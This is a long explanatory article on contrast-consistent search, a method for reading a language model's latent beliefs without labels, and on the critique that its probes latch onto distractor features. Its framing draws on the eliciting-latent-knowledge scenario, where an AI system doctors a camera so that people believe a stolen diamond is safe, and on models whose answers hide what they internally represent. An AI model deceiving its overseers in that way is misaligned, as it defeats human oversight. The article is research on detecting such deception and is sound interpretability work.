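# Distractor features in contrast-consistent search: the critique and the charge that it was contrived

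## What contrast-consistent search does and what was claimed for it

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out which statements a language model represents as true by examining its internal computation instead of its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022). A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads a text, and CCS trains a small classifier, or probe, to read "true" or "false" from them. Unusually, the training uses no labels showing which statements are true. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the method finds whatever yes-or-no feature stands out most in the activations. They supported this partly by planting such features in the text,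 for instance a random word or the opinion of a character called Alice. The dispute since then has been about whether planted features make a fair test.

CCS addresses a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing among plans, and it judges each plan by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some plans end with the diamond gone and the camera doctored to show it still in place. To predict that image, the predictor must somehow represent the doctoring, but people see only the image. Training the system to answer questions, using cases simple enough for people to know the answers, does not guarantee that it will report the doctoring. It could answer all of those cases correctly by reporting either what the predictor has worked out or what a human watching the camera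 would believe. These two strategies give different answers only where humans are fooled, and nobody has labels to train on for those cases.

Language models raise the same difficulty. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. There is evidence that models' activations contain information missing from their answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that rankings based on models' intermediate computations were better at placing correct answers above incorrect ones than rankings based on their output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%. In some cases a model ranked the right answer first internally but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

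CCS is an early example of what researchers now call unsupervised elicitation, the attempt to get true answers out of a model without labelled examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns) later described a different algorithm that competes with training on human labels. The field has no dependable method yet. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no technique that reliably performs well on the three difficulties it tested.

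### One film review, step by step

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) begins by turning a question into a contrast pair, which is the same question written twice with opposite answers appended. In an example from Burns and colleagues, the question is whether the sentiment of the review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. The version called x⁺ ends with "positive" and the version called x⁻ ends with "negative", so exactly one of them is true.

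The model processes each half separately, and the experimenter records its activations, by default those of the last layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The two results, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), are points in a space with many dimensions (4,096 for GPT-J, one of the models in the study).

These two points differ for two reasons. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and one is true while the other is false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is the same for every review in the dataset and very easy to pick up. Hence the normalisation step. The experimenter averages the activations of all the x⁺ texts to get μ⁺ and all the x⁻ texts to get μ⁻, and subtracts each average from its own group:

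φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Subtracting the average removes whatever the word "positive" adds equally to every x⁺ text. It should leave only how each review fits or clashes with the word after it. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, a step they considered less essential, and Farquhar and colleagues divided by the standard deviation. Vikrant Varma, one of the DeepMind critics, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that without the subtraction, any other salient difference between the two halves, most obviously the appended word, could become what separates them. He doubted that subtraction leaves only the truth value.

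The step also depends on the make-up of the data. If every review in the set were favourable, every x⁺ text would be true, so the average μ⁺ would contain the truth along with the word "positive", and subtraction would remove both. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer appeared equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance can make the method fail. Balancing a dataset takes some knowledge of the answers, so this limits how far the method can be called label-free.

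Next comes the probe itself. It multiplies the normalised activations by a list of weights θ, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into something readable as a probability. The weights θ define a direction in the activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction a text lies. Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts only θ and b, so as to minimise this loss, averaged over all contrast pairs:

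L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term. It rewards a probe whose two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would satisfy it perfectly, which is why Burns and colleagues added the confidence term on the right. That term rewards pushing the smaller of the two outputs towards zero. A few invented outputs show how the terms combine:

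| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

No entry in the table depends on whether the review was favourable. The loss is lowest when the probe assigns a probability of 1 to one half of each pair and 0 to the other, regardless of which half gets the 1.

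Later work suggests that the confidence term does more than stop the probe from giving every statement a probability near 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one term at a time, using a symmetrical version of the confidence term. On IMDb film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone 60%. They argue that an output close to 0 or 1 requires a text that lies far out along the probe's direction, so the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the data vary widely. If that is right, much of the method's success comes from truth being a high-variance direction in these datasets, and less from the logic of negation.

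For each review, the trained probe yields two estimates of the probability that "positive" is the right answer, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and CCS averages them. If the probe gives 0.9 to the "positive" half and 0.2 to the "negative" half, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8. Their average is 0.85, well above the threshold of 0.5.

But an output above 0.5 could mean "positive" or "negative". A probe that gives high values to all the true statements has a mirror image that gives high values to all the false ones, and the two have the same loss when the outputs for a statement and its negation add up to one. Burns and colleagues therefore scored the test set both ways and kept the better score. Farquhar and colleagues, who did the same, call this truth-disambiguation. It uses one bit of information from the true labels. Burns and colleagues also sketched a method that does not need the labels, though they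 did not use it in their evaluations. If two statements land in different groups, one of them must be false, so the compound statement "both are true" is also false, and the group it lands in is the false one.

That one bit changes what counts as a good score, because a probe that would score below 50% has its answers flipped. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a re-run of the experiments, reports that untrained probes with random weights average about 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth, and that he doubted random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both of his points seem fair, but 50% is still the wrong baseline for judging a CCS result, and Farquhar and colleagues used random probes as the baseline in their own experiments.

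### Plainer methods and a ceiling

There are simpler ways than CCS to look for a direction using the contrast pairs. One is to subtract the two normalised activations of each pair and apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Each pair then goes into one of two groups, depending on which side of zero it falls along that direction. Burns and colleagues also tested this method. Farquhar and colleagues added k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, here two, by their distance to the cluster centres. Like CCS, neither method uses labels, and both need the same truth-disambiguation afterwards.

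PCA contains no explicit mention of probability or negation, but it is less foreign to CCS than it looks. Schouten and Bloem recall a textbook identity, which Nora Belrose and her colleagues had earlier applied to this method. If a and b are the positions of the two halves along some direction, then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

A direction scores high when the positions along it spread widely, which resembles confidence, and when the two halves of a pair tend to fall on opposite sides, which resembles consistency.

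Logistic regression, an ordinary supervised classifier, is trained on the activations of both halves of each contrast pair together with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues treat its accuracy as the highest that a linear probe on the activations could be expected to reach.

### The results of December 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film and product reviews, sorting articles by topic, choosing the more likely ending of a story and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them, and phrased each task in about nine ways. They trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

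The study mainly compared the method with zero-shot answers, where the model is asked without examples and its answer is the one it gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer word regardless of the question, so the study also calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until each word came up half the time. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the means leave out the sixth model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

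| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| PCA on pair differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS's headline result was a four-point gain in average accuracy over calibrated zero-shot answers, from 67.2% to 71.2%, which closes about a quarter of the distance to the supervised ceiling. T5 alone supplies more than half of the gain, and without it the average advantage is under two points. PCA comes within about a point of CCS, which suggests that the contrast pairs and the normalisation step account for most of the performance, whatever method follows them. Burns and colleagues interpreted the PCA result more favourably, arguing that truth must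 be a salient feature, one that stands out in the activations, if so crude a method can find it.

A probe can beat the model's answers without uncovering anything hidden. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 62.8% without calibration, so correcting the model's lean towards one answer word already removes about half of CCS's apparent advantage. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case, where a model answers YES on every trial and scores exactly 50%, although the correct verdict can be recovered at every stage between the activations and the answer. The model fails at the last step, when it turns the verdict into a word.

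CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of a question. Across different wordings, its standard deviation averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers.

Probes trained on one task often worked on another with different answer words, which is some evidence that they had found truth rather than a quirk of each dataset. Those trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same task. The re-run in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* supports this, since a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate ones. The re-run also found at least twenty probes at right angles to one another with similar accuracy, though Burns replied that they might all be sorting the statements in the same way.

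Accuracy varies a good deal between datasets. On Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem got 93% on Amazon reviews, but 59% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. On some datasets, accuracy also depended on the seed, the random starting point of training.

### The misleading prefix

In the experiment most relevant to the original purpose, Burns and colleagues tried to make the model answer wrongly. They put seven questions with absurd answers before each example, such as that human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate the bad answers while its activations still held the right ones. With UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

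This is evidence that a CCS probe can stay accurate when the model's outputs get worse, but the evidence is narrow. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even rose, from 56.0% to 59.2%. Burns and colleagues also report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model taking on the role of someone who gives false answers.

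The test was also limited because the prefix was the same for every example and for both halves of every contrast pair. A constant prefix cannot divide a dataset into two groups, so it gives the probe no rival feature to find. A rival feature has to vary from one example to the next, as a random word or a stated opinion does in the DeepMind experiments. The test also would not have exposed a probe that followed the wrong speaker. If the prefix had led the model to represent someone who gets every yes-or-no question wrong, that person's answers would be the exact reverse of the truth, and truth-disambiguation would have reversed them and scored them as correct.

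Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not tested models that actively lie, and that CCS can work only if a model can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. They called their results an initial step.

### Why truth was supposed to be special

According to the 2022 paper, contrast-consistent search can find truth without labels because truth obeys consistency conditions that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

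The idea is intuitively plausible. Most properties of a film review, such as its length, its subject or the fame of its actors, are the same in both halves of the contrast pair. A probe that read off one of these would give both halves the same output, which the loss penalises. The appended word differs between the halves, but in the same way for every review, and the normalisation step is meant to remove this difference. A rival feature would have to flip within each pair, in a direction that depends on the review. Truth does this, since "positive" makes a true statement after a favourable review and a false one after a hostile review, and it is hard at first to think of much else that does. Burns expected that future models might hold a few other truth-like features, such as what a human would say, and proposed to list the candidates and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues rejected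 the premise that the candidates are few, with a proof that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well.

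## The critics' theoretical case: the objective fits any yes-or-no feature

The proof needs little beyond the formula for the loss. Farquhar and colleagues take any yes-or-no feature of the questions and write it as h, so that h(q) is 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it lacks it. Truth is one such feature, but so is beginning with the word "What", or the result of a coin tossed once for each question. They then define a probe whose output on the "yes" half of each contrast pair is h(q), and whose output on the "no" half is the opposite:

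p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Theorem 1 is that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and that its answers are exactly h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which equals zero. The confidence term is also zero, because h is always 0 or 1 and so the smaller of h and 1 − h is 0. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))], which equals h.

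Four invented questions illustrate this. Each proposes an answer and asks whether it is correct. One half of the contrast pair adds "yes" to the question, and the other adds "no".

| Question | Truth | Begins with "What" | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | "What" probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France: Paris? | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| What is the largest planet: Mars? | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
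| Who wrote *Hamlet*: Shakespeare? | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Who painted the *Mona Lisa*: Rembrandt? | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe's two outputs add up to one and one of them is 0, so both probes have zero loss on all four questions. The truth probe gets every question right, while the "What" probe gets the two middle ones wrong. Truth-disambiguation does not help, because reversing the "What" probe's answers still leaves half of them wrong. There are sixteen ways to assign yes or no to four questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. For the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues took from most of their datasets, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ such assignments, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

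The opening word of a question can satisfy the loss, even though it is the same in both halves of the pair, because the probe in the theorem combines it with the appended answer, much as a truth probe combines a review with the word after it. The probe gives a high output to "yes" after a "What" question and to "no" after any other. Filan gave Varma a more extreme example: a probe could judge the answer to "Are cats mammals?" by whether Tony Abbott is prime minister of Australia, and the loss would be the same.

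### Flipping answers without changing the loss

The probe in Theorem 1 outputs exact zeros and ones, which a real CCS probe can only approach because its sigmoid never reaches them. Theorem 2 covers probes with outputs in between. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each output p with 1 − p on both halves of those questions' pairs leaves the loss unchanged but reverses the probe's answers to them.

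For the consistency term, it helps to rearrange the bracket as p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1. After the flip it becomes

(1 − p(x⁺)) + (1 − p(x⁻)) − 1 = −[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]

and squaring removes the minus sign. The averaged answer changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, so a "yes" becomes a "no" (leaving aside an answer of exactly 0.5). To obtain a probe that follows some arbitrary feature g, one flips only the questions on which the original probe disagrees with g.

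The confidence term needs a correction before the argument goes through. In its original form it falls when an output is near 0 but takes no account of outputs near 1. That is why a pair of outputs at 0.9 has more than twice the loss of a pair at 0.1, although both pairs are equally inconsistent and equally far from 0.5. The bias also shows in a probe that gives the same output k to every text. Its loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues credit this observation to Fabien Roger, who re-ran the 2022 experiments. They see no reason to want a downward bias, so they use a symmetrical version:

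min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

The best constant outputs are now 0.4 and 0.6, equally far from 0.5. A flip only changes the order of the four numbers in the braces, so the smallest stays the same.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "yes" half and 0.2 to the "no" half, so the averaged answer is 0.85. Its symmetrical loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. After the flip, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8 and the averaged answer is 0.15, but the loss is still 0.02. With the original confidence term, the flip would lower the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, only because the new outputs are lower.

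Little of the critics' case depends on this correction. Theorem 1 holds for the original loss. Theorem 2 also holds for it whenever a probe's two outputs add up to one, because flipping the outputs then only swaps them. The original term differs between a probe and its flipped version only when the probe is inconsistent, and it then favours low outputs, whichever answer is true.

### Probes that exist and probes that training finds

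Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems prove the unwanted probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

The restriction to linear probes gives more protection against arbitrary features when there is more data. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 600 contrast pairs in a single wording supply only 1,200 points. Unless those points have unusual linear dependencies, some linear probe can fit any pattern of answers to them except the same answer to every question, which the normalisation step rules out. Burns and colleagues trained on about nine wordings at once, or roughly 10,800 points, and with that many points a linear probe is not guaranteed to fit every pattern. A memorised pattern would also be useless on new questions, whereas CCS probes often carry over to new questions and even to new tasks. The serious alternatives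 to truth are therefore features that the language model represents in a regular way across many texts, rather than the coin toss.

Burns and colleagues had written that few other features *in a language model* would satisfy the consistency conditions. The theorems refute the idea that negation consistency singles out truth among the features a model represents. They cannot establish how many other features in a model satisfy the conditions, because they cover every possible function of the questions, and no model represents most of those functions. The critics argue separately that a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. This argument is plausible, but it is not a proof.

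Unlike labels, the CCS loss does not fix a probe's answers to the training questions. This difference remains even though, as a defender could point out, no training objective determines what a classifier will do on new data. Supervised training also leaves open countless functions that agree on the training questions and disagree elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to work by Locatello and colleagues (2019) on "disentangled" representations, in which separate parts of a network's internal code stand for separate properties of the data. These representations also seemingly cannot be identified without supervision.

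If the loss does not distinguish between the candidate features, the one that CCS finds must depend on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This bias could depend on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm or the language model, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these leads to truth. The case for CCS therefore rests on an empirical claim about which feature training favours. The critics tested this claim by planting random words in the text, but the 2022 experiments had already provided some evidence.

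### How much the consistency term contributes

In May 2023 Scott Emmons argued that contrast pairs, rather than the new loss, were responsible for most of CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues cite his estimate that PCA on the pair differences is roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, and say that their own experiments largely agree. This ratio of raw accuracies somewhat overstates how close PCA comes to CCS, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Based on the average accuracies in the 2022 study, PCA's improvement over guessing is about 95% of CCS's.

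Those averages leave out T0, where PCA reached only 65.3% against 77.6% for CCS. Burns and colleagues also tried a third method, which finds a direction along which the pair differences form two separate clusters. It scored 79.0% on T0 without a consistency term, so CCS's lead over PCA there doesn't show that the term helps.

Farquhar and colleagues obtained similar results on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means did as well as CCS or better across the model's layers. At the layer used for the main experiments, their results also varied less from seed to seed.

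They then checked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers to individual questions. Two methods can agree often because both are usually right. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, they agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 68% when both are 80% accurate. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every combination of model and dataset tested. But some excess agreement is likely even between methods that work quite differently, because both read the same activations and an ambiguous review may well mislead any probe.

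The variance identity shows that PCA on pair differences favours directions along which the two halves of a pair are negatively correlated, which undermines the claim by Farquhar and colleagues that PCA ignores consistency entirely. PCA's success therefore shows that the particular CCS loss is unnecessary, but leaves open whether some form of negation consistency is needed. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry and colleagues, 2023) supports this narrower conclusion. It reports high accuracy with several loss functions and concludes that the method's success comes from the paired data, although Fry and colleagues used labels to tune a setting in the new losses. Farquhar and colleagues add that these probes were accurate even though their outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes it hard to read the outputs as probabilities.

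Schouten and Bloem tested the consistency term by training probes with and without it on four datasets besides IMDb. Probes trained on the confidence term alone scored between 94% and 100%, never more than three points below the full loss. Probes trained on the consistency term alone scored between 64% and 70%, and two changes designed to stop them from outputting 0.5 for every input did not close the gap. The consistency term did make training steadier, however. On Spanish–English translations, the standard deviation across seeds was eight points without it and close to zero with it.

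EleutherAI, a research group that spent part of 2023 trying to improve on CCS, ran a harder test and published the results in 2024. The test used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. The researchers trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder ones in Bob's. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over all layers, with standardised prompt templates, the best settings scored 0.648, and all of these rewarded variance and left out negation consistency. An equal mix of the two scored 0.611. The group had expected variance to be useless because it has no principled connection to truth. The result shows no benefit from consistency, but it is little guide to how harmful consistency is,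 because the differences are small, the probes are weak, and the group itself called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

The best evidence for the consistency term comes from activations at a different token. When Schouten and Bloem used the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself, PCA's accuracy fell almost to chance on three datasets where CCS still did well. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

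| Dataset | CCS (median) | PCA, top component | Best of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities and countries | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

In these cases, truth was present in a high-variance direction, but another direction varied more. PCA picked that other direction, and CCS did not. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a good probe should look for directions in which the two halves of a pair are opposed *relative to* how widely the data vary. Their own methods built on this idea matched CCS on all three datasets. Consistency therefore does seem to help, by discarding directions along which the halves of a pair do not oppose each other. It cannot help against the features the theorems describe, which flip within each pair as truth does.

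In the March 2023 re-run, Roger found twenty or more accurate probes at right angles to one another. On UnifiedQA, forbidding the direction of the first probe reduced accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as proof that more than one knowledge-like classifier exists. Because all of these probes are accurate, they show that the loss does not determine a unique direction, but they do not show that CCS strays from truth. Roger's measurements of the loss are harder to reconcile with the original theory. On questions held out from training, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes were often right about these questions even when their outputs were not consistent.

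### Truth as the most salient part of a sentence

This is all compatible with a more modest defence of CCS, which Filan put to Varma. Most of what a plain sentence conveys is its content, but a model predicting what comes next also has reason to track whether that content is true, because a speaker who has just said something false may say more false things. Truth might therefore stand out in the activations. If so, a method that finds the most salient contrast between "yes" and "no" would find truth.

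Some support for this comes from the 2022 experiments, in which Burns and colleagues trained CCS on very small samples. It sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, though results varied widely between datasets. A single pair places almost no constraint on the probe, since nearly any direction that separates its two halves can satisfy the loss. The probe's accuracy must therefore come from how the activations are arranged, and truth must be prominent in that arrangement. Burns and colleagues themselves presented the result as a sign that truth is salient.

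But salience varies with the model and the task. For T5 on DBpedia, a dataset of short texts sorted by topic, Farquhar and colleagues found that the unsupervised methods all scored around chance while logistic regression solved the task. The information was in the activations, but it apparently did not stand out enough for a method without labels to find it.

Varma accepted the defence in part. He told Filan that for simple statements, one might hope the strongest direction in the activations represents whether the model believes the statement is true, assuming it has such beliefs. He was less hopeful about text that leads a model to represent someone's point of view. For example, a passage might contain a claim that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not, followed by a false claim that Republicans would also endorse. It would then be useful for the model to represent both whether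 the second claim is true and whether a Republican would believe it. Both features flip when the claim is negated, so both satisfy the CCS loss, and Varma saw no way to tell in advance which would be more salient.

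## The critics' experiments: planted words and stated opinions

Nobody has a list of the beliefs that a model attributes to Republicans. But an experimenter who plants a feature in the text knows its value for every question, and can check whether a method finds it instead of truth. Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind. They appended a random word to film reviews, inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and described an Alice who always gives the wrong answer about companies. In each experiment they compared a default prompt, close to those of the 2022 study, with a modified prompt that contained the planted feature. (A separate experiment on questions from TruthfulQA planted nothing and only changed the instructions.)

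The main results come from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiments on T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They used three of the ten original datasets: IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage) and DBpedia (short texts to be matched to one of two topics). They left out the others for legal reasons or because the 2022 accuracies on them were poor. The second reason is sensible, because an experiment can't show a large drop in accuracy on a dataset where the method already barely works.

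Farquhar and colleagues trained probes from 50 seeds and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. Theorem 1 implies that choosing the lowest-loss run would not necessarily have helped. Farquhar and colleagues also used a single wording for each task instead of about nine. The difference between the two approaches was small on ordinary prompts. On Chinchilla, a single wording was slightly worse for BoolQ and slightly better for IMDb.

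### Two scores for each probe

Each probe in the random-word and stated-opinion experiments gets two scores, one for how well its answers match the correct ones and one for how well they match the planted feature, such as the word at the end of the prompt. Because the experimenters assign the words at random, all four combinations of sentiment and word are about equally common. The table shows how two probes would answer if the one that follows the word happens to treat "Banana" as positive.

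| Review | Planted word | Probe that follows sentiment | Probe that follows the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | positive | positive |
| Favourable | Shed | positive | negative |
| Hostile | Banana | negative | positive |
| Hostile | Shed | negative | negative |

The probe that follows the word is right about the sentiment in two rows out of four. A sentiment score of 50% could therefore mean that a probe has found the word or that it has found nothing, and the word score is needed to distinguish the two. A probe can match both sentiment and word when they suggest the same answer, but only one when they conflict. Each case covers about half of the reviews, so the two scores can add up to at most about 150%.

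A low sentiment score would reveal little about CCS if the modified prompt had removed the sentiment from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues checked this with logistic regression on the same activations, and report that it worked well in all their experiments. However, they measured its accuracy on its training examples, which a linear classifier may have memorised, so a high score is weak evidence that the information is present. The same caution applies to logistic regression's success with T5-11B on DBpedia, where the unsupervised methods failed.

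A replication provides better evidence that a linear probe could still find the sentiment, at least in Mistral-7B. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) repeated the experiments on smaller models, using 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. On Mistral-7B, logistic regression identified the sentiment with 94% accuracy when the prompts ended in random words and 85% when they contained Alice's opinion.

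### Banana and Shed

The default IMDb prompt gives the review, followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and one of the two answers. The modified prompt adds a full stop and then "Banana" for a random half of the reviews or "Shed" for the rest. Both prompts in a contrast pair get the same word.

CCS, PCA and k-means all classified sentiment well on Chinchilla with the default prompt. With the modified prompt, their sentiment accuracy fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means scored highly on the planted word instead. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but their results split into two groups. A substantial number identified the word with 100% accuracy, and the others did not. Since sentiment accuracy was at chance, the probes that missed the word had apparently not found the sentiment either.

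Farquhar and colleagues also plotted the activations along the three directions of greatest variance. With the modified prompt, the points formed two prominent groups, one for each word, and the division between positive and negative reviews was visible but weaker. This fits their explanation that both features are present and the methods find the more salient one.

Later work by Schouten and Bloem helps explain why CCS depended on the seed. They ran 30 seeds on each of nine datasets and measured how strongly the two halves of the contrast pairs opposed each other along different directions. Every seed gave almost the same accuracy when a single direction stood out, as on Amazon reviews. CCS was unreliable when the opposition was spread over several directions. On SNLI, a dataset similar to RTE, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Planting a word creates a second strong candidate direction,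 so one would expect the seeds to split.

The loss of sentiment accuracy is harder to interpret because the activations come from the last token, which is part of the answer in the default prompt but part of the planted word in the modified one. The modification therefore both adds a distractor and moves the measurement from the answer to the distractor. The choice of token can matter a great deal for PCA even without a planted word, as Schouten and Bloem found when they used the full stop after the answer. A control in which every prompt ended in "Banana" would have shown how much of the lost accuracy came from competition between the features and how much from reading the activations in a worse place, but Farquhar and colleagues do not report one. Such a control would not change the finding that PCA and k-means picked out the planted word.

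T5-11B showed a pattern on IMDb similar to Chinchilla's, though with lower accuracies. Laurito and colleagues replicated the experiment with words drawn at random from a text corpus. With Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 53% accuracy on sentiment and PCA 51%, while the CCS probes had high accuracy on the planted word. Results across five other small models were broadly comparable.

BoolQ gave roughly the same result as IMDb on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it is a weaker demonstration. On Chinchilla, accuracy was not high even with the default prompt, so the planted word could not lower it as much.

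On DBpedia, by contrast, PCA and k-means still did well at finding the correct topic on Chinchilla. A plot of the activations shows why: the most prominent division was whether the first of the two topics was correct, and the division between "Banana" and "Shed" came second. CCS sometimes found the correct topic and sometimes the word, depending on the seed. In the same model, then, the same two words displaced truth on one task but often failed to on another. That agrees with the claim that these methods follow the most salient feature, but it also means that an arbitrary distractor does not always displace truth.

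T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the planted word. The unsupervised methods could still recover the correct answers from its activations, although some CCS probes learned the word. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model's activations more robust.

T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance may have a less general explanation. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists T0-SF, a collection derived from the training tasks of T0, among the fine-tuning data of the Flan-T5 family. T0's training had covered nine of the ten datasets in the 2022 study. T5-FLAN-XXL may therefore have been trained on some of the tasks in these experiments, which might make the correct answer stand out in its activations. If so, its resistance would give little assurance about unfamiliar questions, which are the ones people want an unsupervised method for. Farquhar and colleagues do not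 test either explanation.

### Alice states her opinion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything as drastic as "Banana" and "Shed". Their next experiment used a feature somewhat related to the task. In the modified prompt, Alice is an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, and everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. Either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, follows the review. The prompt then continues with "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. The last token belongs to the answer in both the default and the modified prompt, which avoids the complication with "Banana" and "Shed".

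On Chinchilla and IMDb, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS results no longer split into two groups. In the plot, the activations separated mainly by Alice's opinion, and each of those two groups had subgroups for favourable and hostile reviews.

This result held up across more conditions than the random-word result. On all three datasets, the methods usually found Alice's opinion in both Chinchilla and T5-11B. Farquhar and colleagues also repeated the IMDb, BoolQ and DBpedia tests at different layers of Chinchilla. The methods predicted Alice's view at every layer they examined, so choosing another layer would not have solved the problem.

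They then varied how often Alice gave her opinion, from zero to seven times, using short sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." For Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention was enough for the methods to find her opinion. A single mention had too little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the main comparison for that model used five. The methods then mostly found Alice's opinion there too, although the CCS results again varied with the seed. The need for five mentions is a substantial qualification about how often the problem would occur in practice, because few texts repeat an opinion five times in a row. But the gradual increase supports the salience explanation, since only the amount of text expressing the distractor changed.

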